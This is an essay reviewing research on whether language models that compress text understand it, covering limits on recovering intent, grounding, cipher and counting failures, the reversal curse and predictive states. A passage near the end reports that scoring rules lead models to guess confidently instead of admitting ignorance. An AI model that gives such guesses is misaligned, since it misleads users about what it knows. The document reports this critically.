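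Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there. The impossibility result depends on requiring perfect answers in contexts of unlimited size. They note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find m quickly by repeatedly halving the range. A person who could only run the same tests would fail too, so the limit isn't specific to machines. It also matters little for compression, because an error about m that shows up only beyond the largest number anyone writes down doesn't make any prediction worse.

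### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker means

Merrill and colleagues were concerned with the values that expressions have in a language. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask about intent, meaning what a particular speaker wants to convey on a particular occasion. Let M now stand for the intended meaning, U for the utterance and C for the context, which includes everything except the current utterance: who is speaking, what they can see, what they said a minute ago. H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning, in bits, that remains on average for someone who has only the utterance. It splits into two parts:

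H(M|U) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U).

H(M|U,C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is small, because people usually understand each other. I(M;C|U) is the information about the meaning that the context adds for someone who already has the utterance.

The ceiling follows in two steps. A language model computes its internal activations from the utterance, so they can't contain more information about the meaning than the utterance does. And if the utterance leaves a lot of uncertainty, guesses based on it must often be wrong. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this exact. If there are K possible meanings and p is the probability of guessing correctly, then

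p ≤ 1 − [H(M|U) − h(p)] / log(K − 1),

where h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The reasoning is that two things remain unknown after a guess: whether it was right, which accounts for at most h(p) bits, and if it was wrong, which of the other K − 1 meanings was the right one. No amount of training appears in the formula, so the ceiling applies to a perfect learner with unlimited data.

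Cheng and Cotterell first tried this on toy languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen utterances. Ten of the utterances always mean the same thing. Each of the other five has a different meaning in each context. Utterance 11, for example, has meaning 3 in context 2 and meaning 6 in context 5. Anyone who knows the context can decode these five with certainty, but without it all ten meanings are equally likely, which leaves 3.32 bits of uncertainty.

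If speakers use the two kinds of utterance equally often, H(M|U) is 1.66 bits, and solving the inequality gives a ceiling of about 74 percent. The best possible guesser scores 55 percent, because it gets all of the plain utterances right and a tenth of the cipher ones. The theorem therefore gives a valid ceiling, but the true limit can be well below it.

The first test on a natural language used Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun that the situation makes obvious. After dinner, for example, "have gum?" can mean "do you have gum?" The data were 904,996 short television subtitles, of which 20.3 percent had a dropped pronoun. Using a sample of these subtitles, Cheng and Cotterell trained small networks to identify which of twelve pronouns was intended from the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The ceiling was 0.94 (0.93 in the accompanying chart). A simple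 rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise defaults to "I" scored 0.85, and the models did not do considerably better.

These scores look high because four fifths of the sentences contain the answer. On the sentences with a dropped pronoun, the rule is right only about a quarter of the time, and the ceiling corresponds to roughly two thirds. Cheng and Cotterell count thirteen possible forms of utterance, one for each pronoun and one for the gap, so their calculation of the ceiling seems to leave out information from the rest of the sentence. A system that reads the whole sentence could in principle score above that ceiling.

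The other test used a game in which two players see the same three colour chips and one describes a target chip for the other to click. "Blue" is a good description if the other chips are red and green, but it doesn't specify the shade. In 38,975 rounds where the listener had clicked correctly, Cheng and Cotterell tried to recover the target colour from the description alone. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the target in a colour space whose three dimensions each run from 0 to 1. The ceiling on accuracy was 0.70, and all six models stayed below it. This ceiling is also an estimate, made with a classifier that reads the models' own activations, so descriptions that the models encode poorly would also lower it.

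Three of the six models had trained on images as well as text, but they had no clear advantage with the pronouns. The theorem explains this, because training on images gives a model no information about who is holding the gum now.

### What the ceiling does not cover

The ceiling applies to a system that gets one utterance and nothing else. Earlier conversation counts as context in Cheng and Cotterell's model, yet language models normally receive it, along with anything else that comes earlier in the text. If T stands for this preceding text, the remaining uncertainty is

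H(M|U,T) = H(M|U,C) + I(M;C|U,T),

and the last term shrinks as T describes more of the situation. A script that names the speaker and the listener, or a novel whose narrator has just mentioned the garlic at dinner, may leave the unwritten context with almost nothing to add. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of added context to future work.

The ceiling also doesn't separate those who understand a language from those who don't. A native speaker of Mandarin who saw only the subtitle "have gum?" would be in the same position as the models, and nobody would conclude that they had never learned Mandarin. Cheng and Cotterell argue that a system cannot learn what it cannot represent. But a system that fails to recover the intent behind one line could still learn what such lines mean in general from the many cases where the surrounding text makes the pronoun clear. In their experiments, the small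 networks even train on utterances paired with the correct meanings, which the octopus lacks.

The decomposition clearly shows how a model can compress a text fully without recovering its meaning. Prediction loss counts only the bits needed to encode the text. If a dropped pronoun makes no difference to any later word, a model can reach the lowest possible loss without identifying it. But if the next line is "No, I finished it", working out who was asked helps the model predict that reply.

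### Meaning without reference

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue that meaning does not depend on reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for. People understand "justice", which has no visible referent, and "aphid-sized accordion", which has no referent at all. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" has little to do with what stamps look like, since we can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, too small to see, or bigger than a house. Something is a stamp because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which for a stamp include payment, letters and delivery.

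A text predictor could plausibly learn relations of this kind. Piantadosi and Hill give a reason very close to the compression argument. Human conceptual roles generated the text, so one can infer them from it, much as one can infer gravity from the moon's movements. They also cite a mathematical result that makes Sutskever's comparison of text to a shadow more precise. For some physical systems that move in several dimensions, one can reconstruct the geometry of the whole motion from a recording of a single changing quantity. This doesn't prove that the same is true of text and thought, and they offer it mainly as a warning against trusting intuition about what a learner could recover.

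Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus is missing something, such as what coconuts look like. But people meant something by "water" before they knew it was H2O or could identify it by its composition. Piantadosi and Hill see reference as one optional part of a word's role, and the octopus knows other parts.

Bender and Koller would answer that this is about something other than meaning, which they define as a link between language and something outside it. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a more serious problem. Indefinitely many networks of concepts could be internally consistent, and relations among concepts cannot by themselves make one of those networks a description of our world.

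Experiments suggest that a model trained on text may need little more to connect its words to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few colour names with their numerical screen codes and asked for the codes of other colours. GPT-3 did well, though memory may explain part of this, since web pages list such codes. Memory is less likely to explain their other test, in which GPT-3 learned direction words from a few examples in small grids of text characters and could still apply them when the experimenters rotated the grids. Other researchers found that the internal geometry of 12 language models trained only on text resembles that of networks trained on images. If the octopus developed a similar structure from text, it might need to see only a few labelled objects to connect much of its vocabulary to the world. Text would then have taught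 it something about coconuts, though it would still need those few examples from another source.

### How a model's states could refer

A model may also be able to refer to things without direct contact with them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 book, describes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that models inherit reference from the people whose writing they learn from. Most of us have had no contact with the mathematician Peano, yet we can talk about him because we belong to a community that has used his name since he was alive. The book also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

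*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2026) sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have a history of selection, in which evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information. Smoke fails the second condition. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges meet both, because evolution kept them for detecting edges. This history also makes error possible, because a cell selected to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge.

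Text-trained models can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who saw the world and wrote about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training to argue that models can meet the second. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, success depends on facts about the world, so training preserves states that carry information about those facts. They argue only "more tentatively" that prediction alone might be enough, and find this most plausible in tightly rule-governed domains such as board games.

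That order of confidence is awkward for the compression argument, which is about prediction. Suppose every book overstated a mountain's height by 100 metres. Training for prediction would favour an internal state that tracked the printed height, while training for accuracy, with a checker who had measured the mountain, would favour one that tracked the true height. One could say that the first state refers to the mountain and gets its height wrong, or equally that its function was only to track what people write. In most domains, the training history doesn't settle which description is right.

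Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the relevant kind of grounding is the connection to things in the world but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Even a complete solution would not show that a system understands language because, as Coelho Mollo and Millière state, a system could have states that refer without having a mind or understanding language.

### Images, feedback and action

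Bender and Koller's thesis covers only systems trained on form alone. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from text with photographs, or from conversations with a record of whether the participants understood each other. Leading models no longer train on form alone, since many also learn from images, and post-training adds human judgements of answer quality. Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models learn from images, language, the positions of a robot's joints and the actions it takes, so training can preserve internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

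Adding images may not supply what text lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. The network would have far more information about coconuts than the octopus does, but it would still only be continuing records made by others. If the octopus can't grasp meaning because it has never touched the world, neither can this network. If the network can, then pictures and text differ only in degree. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

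Bender and Koller also cite studies of children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, even though television has pictures. In another study, infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a Mandarin speaker played with them, but not from recordings. Bender and Koller take this to show that learners need shared attention and interaction. Applied to language models, this evidence would also rule out learning grammar from text, because children who don't pick up German from television don't pick up its grammar either. Language models plainly do learn grammar from text.

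The newer training on images fits the compression argument easily, because photographs have causes just as sentences do, and one can rewrite all seven premises with "data" in place of "text". But the rewritten argument is about predicting records of the world in general, so anyone who adopts it because text was not enough has conceded Bender and Koller's point about text. Training on feedback and action doesn't fit even the rewritten argument, because learning from rewards isn't prediction. A robot that can fetch a coconut when asked is good evidence against the claim that AI systems cannot connect words to things, but it doesn't show that predicting text would have been enough.

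## The objection that compression is neither understanding nor reliable generalization

Other critics grant that text contains plenty of evidence about the world and that language models compress text very well, but they object to inferring from this that the models understand. A system can shorten a record without understanding what the record is about, and a model whose average loss is low can still make mistakes that nobody who understood the subject would make.

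### The blurry JPEG

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, compares language models to a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied the floor plan of a house with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy gave 14.13 for all three. The copier saved space by storing similar-looking parts of a page only once, and it had treated the three labels as the same. This is lossy compression, which discards some detail and restores an approximation, as JPEG does with photographs. The copier printed the wrong labels sharply, without the blur that would have warned the workers of an error.

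Chiang imagines storing the whole Web on a server with one percent of the necessary space. We would have to keep statistical regularities and discard the exact words, but the server could still answer questions with the gist of the text. Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much the same. He compares its hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, to the wrong room sizes a photocopier printed after compressing a floor plan. With 99 percent of the original gone, he argues, we should expect a good deal of fabrication.

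A language model and an arithmetic coder can together restore a text exactly because the coder works from a file that corrects the model's predictions. A chatbot answers questions without such a file, so in terms of the two-part description length, it has the model but not the encoded data. A model used this way returns only an approximation of most of what it has read.

The blur doesn't show whether the model has learned anything deeper than correlations. Like Gwern, Chiang thinks the best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the principles of arithmetic, and he adds that the resulting calculator could also do sums that aren't in the file. So he accepts the compression argument's account of the best possible compressor, and denies only that GPT-3 was anything like one. GPT-3 nearly always added and subtracted two-digit numbers correctly but got only 10 percent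 right with five digits, and its errors suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. It can't have memorized most of its correct answers, since few web pages contain "245 + 821", but it hadn't learned arithmetic either, although the Web contains explanations of carrying.

Chiang suspects that ChatGPT's essays on economics are the same kind of approximation, and that they impress us because they reword web pages instead of quoting them. Rewording makes the program look like a student who has understood the material rather than a search engine.

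Chiang's arithmetic example is now out of date. Models have become better at sums since GPT-3, and by Chiang's own reasoning, this is some evidence that they have moved towards working like a calculator. Chiang also proposed a test for the JPEG analogy. A JPEG gets worse each time someone saves it again, so the comparison would no longer apply if models began to write text good enough to train new models on. *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, describes how Anthropic has a model write answers and revise them in the light of written principles, then trains it on the revised versions. This only partly meets Chiang's condition, because the revised answers supplement ordinary text and don't replace it.

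The New Atlantis essay also views hallucination differently. It treats reciting memorized passages as the failure, because developers want a model to learn the relationships in its data, much as a reader learns from a book without memorizing it. A model that has learned these relationships produces plausible statements, some of which are false. But the essay acknowledges that a model that routinely produces false statements must at least have a flawed picture of the world or lack proper grounding.

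### Kepler and the stenographer

In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) examine the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan that "comprehension is compression". Their main example is the astronomer Tycho Brahe's catalogue of planetary positions, two decades of observations that Johannes Kepler reduced to three laws. A stenographer could also have made the catalogue much shorter by abbreviating recurring terms. Both would have compressed it, but only Kepler could have predicted where Venus would be a month later. The stenographer's method would only have helped to shorten other books in the same notation.

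Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression always exploits some structure, which may belong to the subject or only to the way someone has written about it. Even a program that makes zip files finds real patterns, such as repeated strings, but it finds nothing about the topic of the text. On their definition, a system understands a domain if it has an internal model of how the domain's parts relate that helps it predict and compress data from the domain. Compression is the "representational shadow" of such a model. We can infer from compression that the system has captured some structure, but we can't infer which structure it has captured.

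This definition is favorable to the understanding claim, but under it, good compression alone does not establish understanding. A language model could compress a physics textbook well because it has learned physics or because it has learned how physicists write, and it has probably learned some of each.

A defender of the compression argument can answer that shorthand saves only a fixed proportion of the space. If each observation takes 40 bits and shorthand halves this, every new observation still takes 20 bits, however long the catalogue gets. With Kepler's laws, a new observation takes only the bits needed to correct the prediction, perhaps 5. Stating the laws takes space too, but in a long enough catalogue the total will still be smaller. So the stenographer is a problem for inferring understanding from *good* compression, but much less of a problem for a claim about the *best* compression.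 A real network lies somewhere between the two, so we have to test whether its competence carries over to new cases, as researchers have done with simulated planetary orbits and taxi routes through Manhattan.

Queloz and Beckmann also explain why machine understanding, if it exists, may differ from ours. People need models that predict well, but also ones they can remember, quickly show to someone deciding whether to trust them, and teach. These needs push us towards a few short principles. A network trained only for accuracy doesn't have to show or teach its model, and it has far more room than a human memory. We should therefore expect what they call "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to state or pass on. They put today's neural networks in this category, along with large climate models. This view is very different from the objection that networks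 only do statistics. But asking for a brief explanation, one of our usual checks of understanding, is less reliable with machines, since a model that has read thousands of explanations of carrying the 1 might repeat one and still add wrongly.

### Compressing the past and handling novelty

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles to test how systems deal with unfamiliar problems, distinguishes compressing existing data from coping with situations that the data did not include. The shortest description of past data leaves out anything not needed to reproduce that data, even if it turns out to be needed later.

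A delivery driver who has only ever driven one route can compress that experience into "left, right, second left". A street map takes much more space and describes the past trips no better, but the driver with the map is the one who can carry on when a road closes. Queloz and Beckmann put the same gap into symbols. What we want is a model M that makes L(D_future|M) small, where D_future is data we haven't seen. What we can actually minimize is

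L(D_past|M) + λL(M),

which is the two-part description length with a weight, λ, on the length of the model. A preference for short models helps against one danger, which is mistaking accidents in the old data for patterns. It doesn't help if the world presents something of a new kind.

How much this matters for language models depends on how varied their data are. If the driver's records covered thousands of routes, with closures and detours, the map would become the shortest description of the past as well. Internet text is more like thousands of routes than like one. Still, researchers can construct tasks that it can't have covered. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that popular models did worse on novel language problems than simple baseline programs. The models tested are now old, but they had already compressed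 a great deal of text.

### How models and people sort words

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for the difference between compression and understanding in how models arrange words. In the 1970s, psychologists asked people to rate how typical various things were of a category, and people rated an orange, for instance, as a more typical fruit than a squash. Shani and colleagues combined three of these studies into a set of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took the vectors (lists of numbers) that more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, use internally for the same words.

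A standard clustering algorithm sorted each model's vectors into as many groups as people had categories. In the best layer of a typical model, the groups matched the human categories at about 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People also consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so if a model arranged birds as people do, its vector for "bird" should be closer to "robin" than to "penguin". But for most models, the correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2. BERT, an older and much smaller model that learned by filling in blanks, reached 0.38.

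Shani and colleagues then scored each grouping of the words by adding two quantities, with lower totals counting as more efficient. The first is complexity, the number of bits you learn about a word's identity from knowing its group. Sorting 16 words into four groups of four gives a complexity of 2 bits, because knowing the group narrows 16 possibilities to 4. The second is distortion, the average squared distance between a word's vector and the centre of its group. The models' groups had lower totals than the human categories for every number of groups tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively and lose nuance, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because these support flexible reasoning.

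The efficiency result is weaker than it sounds. The distances are between the models' own vectors, and the clustering algorithm chooses its groups to keep those distances small. Human categories were not chosen this way, so they would probably score worse whatever the models understood. The compression argument also concerns the exact encoding of text, whereas this kind of compression groups words together and discards their differences. Shani and colleagues found no correlation between a model's efficiency score and its results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but MMLU does not measure prediction loss.

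The typicality result doesn't depend on the efficiency score, so it is better evidence. It suggests that good text predictors can roughly match the boundaries of human concepts but miss most of the differences in typicality within them, at least in the vectors for single words. A model might still rate robins as more typical birds than penguins if prompted. The study could not include the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the vectors.

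### Ciphers and probable answers

Queloz and Beckmann list several signs of understanding besides explanation, including success on hard new cases and errors that follow from the limits of one's model of the subject. Language models' errors often depend instead on how common the words or the task are in text.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that if training rewards guessing what people usually write, models should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13 percent when it was an improbable one. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words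 was 97 percent when the result was a probable sentence and 53 percent when it wasn't.

The familiarity of the task mattered too. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, the usual shift on the internet. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

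The wrong answer is good English, which suggests how the failure arises. When a predictor can't work out the letters with confidence, it falls back on what people tend to write, much as readers do with a smudged word. This is the right policy for ordinary text because it lowers the average loss. But in a cipher the letters fully determine the answer, and someone who understood the rule would apply it equally well to any message.

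These results are from 2023, and later models do much better. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of OpenAI's o1, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems step by step. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent. But it was still more accurate when the correct answer was more probable. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable messages to 92 percent for the most probable. Some of the difference between common and rare tasks also returned when the tests were harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse.

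*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of how to write instructions for models, included the cipher and tested all 25 possible shifts. With only a brief description of the task, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B decoded 44 percent of the words, GPT-4o 80 percent, and OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, 98 percent. So by early 2025 rare shifts were no longer much of an obstacle for the best of these systems. But the words were all probable ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much the other effect has shrunk.

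### Losing count

In 2023, GPT-4 also miscounted 29 letters as 30, a much more common number in text. Counting remains hard for models in 2026. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They lengthened the row step by step to find the longest one each model could count exactly more often than not. Among the models whose limit they could measure, the median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 317.

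Accuracy stays close to perfect up to the limit and then collapses. Some of the wrong answers are off by exactly 100, and others are round numbers regardless of the true count. One leading model could count to 89 when the items were separated by commas but only to 19 when they were separated by section signs, whereas someone who knows how to count can count anything. Step-by-step reasoning did not help overall. Across 77 models that can run with or without it, the median change in the limit from turning it on was zero, though the typical model used 224 times as many tokens.

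Dai and Fan point out that a person with a pencil has no such limit. But the pencil matters, because it lets the person tick off each item. A model can write notes, but it can't mark the row itself, and since all the items look alike, a note such as "40 so far" doesn't show where to resume. A person who had to count 300 identical letters on a screen without pointing at them would probably make mistakes too. To have a small computer program count the items instead, a model would have to copy the row exactly into a request to a tool. When Dai and Fan asked two models to do this, both began to make mistakes after a few hundred items.

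Training on prediction does little to teach this skill, because ordinary text hardly ever contains a long row of identical letters followed by the exact total. The failure therefore shows that real models fall short of ideal predictors on a task that has almost no effect on average loss. It also complicates the idea that encoding something is enough. In six open models, Dai and Fan found that a simple readout from the early layers kept rising with the true count after the models' answers became wrong, though more slowly than before. The later layers failed to turn this signal into the right number.

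### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but not that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it gave a correct name 79 percent of the time. Given the parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. They caution that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, in which case the results would understate its ability.

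Another experiment avoids this problem by using invented people. As *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes it, Berglund and colleagues trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", always with the name first. When asked who directed the film, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

The way training scores predictions helps explain why a model can learn a fact in one order and fail to recall it in the other. A model that reads "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" has to predict the film from the name, but not the name from the film. If the training text never puts the film first, the model is never penalized for failing to predict the name. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, note that the problem persists even with trillions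 of tokens of training text, because some facts are always rare. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, found that GLM, a model trained with a different objective, got about 80 percent of one set of reversed facts right, while Llama got none.

Models do seem to grasp what an inverse relation is. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces reversal failures to word order in the training data and finds that they largely disappear when models see facts in both orders. Models also use facts in their input much more flexibly than facts they have to recall from training. People have a milder version of the same problem, as most of us can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" is not always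 a valid inverse of "A is B", so a model that reversed every statement would also make mistakes.

More recent work suggests that training a model to answer reversed questions may not give it the unified knowledge one would expect from understanding. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models with ordinary next-token training still scored near zero on reversed facts. Training that hid parts of a sentence and made the model restore them raised the score to between 17 and 100 percent, depending on the method and the data, but only if the model sometimes had to predict the name that the reversed question would ask for. When Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the internal activity for a fact and for its reverse, the two were about as far apart as unrelated facts in one kind of model. They also found no consistent step leading from one to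 the other, so the models seem to have stored each fact twice.

This is a problem for the compression argument in particular, because storing a fact twice is bad compression. A short description would contain the fact once, together with a general rule for reversing it. The networks in this study were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and a larger one might find the rule. But the result shows that a network can lower its loss on a set of facts without finding the most compact way to store them.

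### Why an accurate predictor says false things

Chiang treats hallucinations as damage from compression. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by the computer scientists Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, gives a different explanation that applies even to very good predictors. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 70 percent probability happen 70 percent of the time. Training pushes models towards calibration because any systematic overconfidence or underconfidence increases the loss.

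Suppose a base model has to continue "Her birthday is" for someone whose birthday it has never seen. In real text a date nearly always comes next, because the writer knew it. The model achieves the lowest loss its evidence allows by spreading its probability over about 365 dates. But when it generates text it has to pick one, and it will be wrong about 364 times in 365. The resulting sentence doesn't show the uncertainty that the probabilities correctly expressed.

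Kalai and Vempala estimate how often this must happen from the number of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. Similarly, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can infer that there are many still to see. In a later paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues give the example that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The estimate covers only arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from the rest of the text, so it doesn't show that errors in arithmetic are unavoidable.

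Post-training can teach a model to say that it doesn't know, although the model is then no longer a calibrated predictor of ordinary text. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have often trained models to guess instead. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it doesn't know. Hallucination therefore suggests that predicting what someone would write, even perfectly, differs from telling the truth. It is poor evidence that a model has failed to compress its data.

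### How much the failures count against the argument

Sutskever, one of the compression argument's main proponents, has become more critical of the models themselves. In November 2025, he told Dwarkesh Patel that they generalize dramatically worse than people. He was puzzled that they do so well on tests but disappoint in practical use, and suggested that reinforcement learning or the choice of training data might be responsible. He also doubted that making models another hundred times larger would transform what they can do. Models have improved a great deal since then. His remark about generalization is also compatible with his 2023 argument, which was about what a predictor must learn to predict very well, not how much data it needs to learn it. But the remark counts against assuming that present methods bring networks close to that level of prediction in every area.

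Defenders often reply that such failures shrink as prediction improves. The cipher results partly support this, but o1 and o3-mini were trained with reinforcement learning as well as prediction, and their gains may owe more to that. Counting has barely improved. Dai and Fan found that the median counting limit rose only 1.6-fold over the years in which the models came out, while the amount of text models could take in grew about 80-fold.

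The comparison with people helps defenders explain some failures better than others. Anyone may forget whose mother Mary Lee Pfeiffer is, and nobody thinks this shows a lack of understanding. It is harder to imagine a person who can shift letters by 13 places and explain the rule, yet misreads a message shifted by 12 as a remark about the apocalypse.

Defenders can also say that we should expect imperfect predictors to have imperfect models of the world. The failures fit this well, since they cluster where the training text has few examples or where a mistake adds almost nothing to the loss, as with rare ciphers, long rows of identical letters and obscure facts in an unusual order. But if defenders explain every failure by saying that prediction isn't good enough yet, no failure could count against the argument, so they should be willing to name one that would. An obvious candidate is a mistake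 that raises the loss often and by a large amount, and persists however much text the model reads, such as confusing which character is speaking in ordinary dialogue.

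## What optimal prediction does and does not require a model to represent

The models that miscounted letters and misread ciphers were imperfect predictors, so their failures do not show what a perfect predictor would have to represent. That question is mathematical, and physicists answered much of it in the 1980s and 1990s for any process that produces a sequence of symbols.

### Predictive states

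A predictive state is a summary of the past that keeps exactly the information needed to predict the future. Two pasts of a process belong to the same predictive state if each possible future has the same probability after one as after the other. James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the idea in 1989. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved the main theorems about these states, which they call "causal states".

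Suppose two chess players choose every move by looking only at the board. Different orders of opening moves can lead to the same position, and the order then has no effect on how they play from there. Someone predicting the rest of the game can remember the position and forget the moves that led to it.

Knowing the predictive state is as good for prediction as knowing the entire past. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that any other summary that predicts the whole future equally well must contain the predictive state, because merging two predictive states always makes predictions worse. For example, if rain has a 90 percent chance after one kind of day and a 10 percent chance after another, and the two kinds are equally common, a forecaster who distinguishes them has an average log loss of 0.47 bits a day. One who lumps them together can do no better than forecast 50 percent every day,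 for a loss of 1 bit. An optimal predictor can therefore split predictive states into finer ones but can't merge them, so anyone who knew its internal state could work out the predictive state.

This is the nearest thing to a proof of the representation claim, but Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that the probabilities are known exactly and never change over time, whereas language changes and a model learns from a limited sample of it. The theorem also specifies only what information a predictor must keep, not the form it takes. The complete text so far predicts as well as any summary of it can, and it determines the predictive state, so storing the text would satisfy the theorem without computing that state. But a predictor must also turn the past into probabilities, and for some processes it can't do this without working out a hidden fact.

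### A hidden fact that prediction requires

*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* analyses a standard example, the even process, in detail. The process produces a string of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length, as in 0110011110. A machine with two states can produce it. In state A, the machine tosses a fair coin to decide whether to print 0 and stay in A or print 1 and move to B. In state B, it always prints 1 and returns to A.

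The machine spends two thirds of its time in A, where the next symbol is worth 1 bit, and one third in B, where the next symbol is certain. The lowest possible loss is therefore 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.667 bits per symbol. To reach it, a predictor has to track parity, meaning whether the current block of 1s has an odd or even number of symbols so far. If the number is odd, the machine is in B and another 1 must follow. Predictors that use something simpler pay more:

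| What the predictor uses | Bits per symbol |
|---|---|
| Overall frequency of 1s (two thirds) | 0.918 |
| Previous symbol | 0.874 |
| Previous two symbols | 0.792 |
| Previous four symbols | 0.730 |
| Parity of the current block | 0.667 |

Longer windows come closer to 0.667 but never reach it, because a block of 1s can be long enough to fill any window and hide where the block began. *An Algorithm for Pattern Discovery in Time Series* therefore describes the process as having "a kind of infinite memory". Yet a predictor that updates the parity with every symbol needs only one bit of memory. An optimal predictor has to track parity, even though parity never appears as a symbol in the sequence and no table of short sequences contains it.

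A predictor could keep more than parity. It might store the exact number of 1s in the block, or the remainder when that number is divided by four. Both would predict equally well, and either would determine the parity, as the theorem requires.

Predicting ordinary text well can require a model to use information that the nearby words don't contain. On a typewriter, for example, the same mark opens and closes a quotation, so whether the next mark will open or close one depends on whether the number of marks so far is even or odd. The quotation may have begun pages ago. To predict the punctuation and tone of a long speech well, a model has to use the fact that someone is still speaking, although the text doesn't repeat it in every sentence.

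The even process also shows a limit of the theorem. The sequence 010 never occurs in it, so a predictor's behaviour after 010 has no effect on its loss. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that two predictors can be equally accurate and equally simple yet disagree about pasts that never happen. People often give language models inputs that nobody would otherwise have written, and predicting ordinary text perfectly would do little or nothing to constrain how a model responds to them.

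### The next token and the whole future

The theorem concerns predictors of the entire future, while training scores a language model on one token at a time. Predicting only the next token can require a model to represent less. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* includes a process that repeatedly prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a summary used only to predict the second can leave the first out. The first bit does help determine the third, so a summary used to predict the whole future has to include it.

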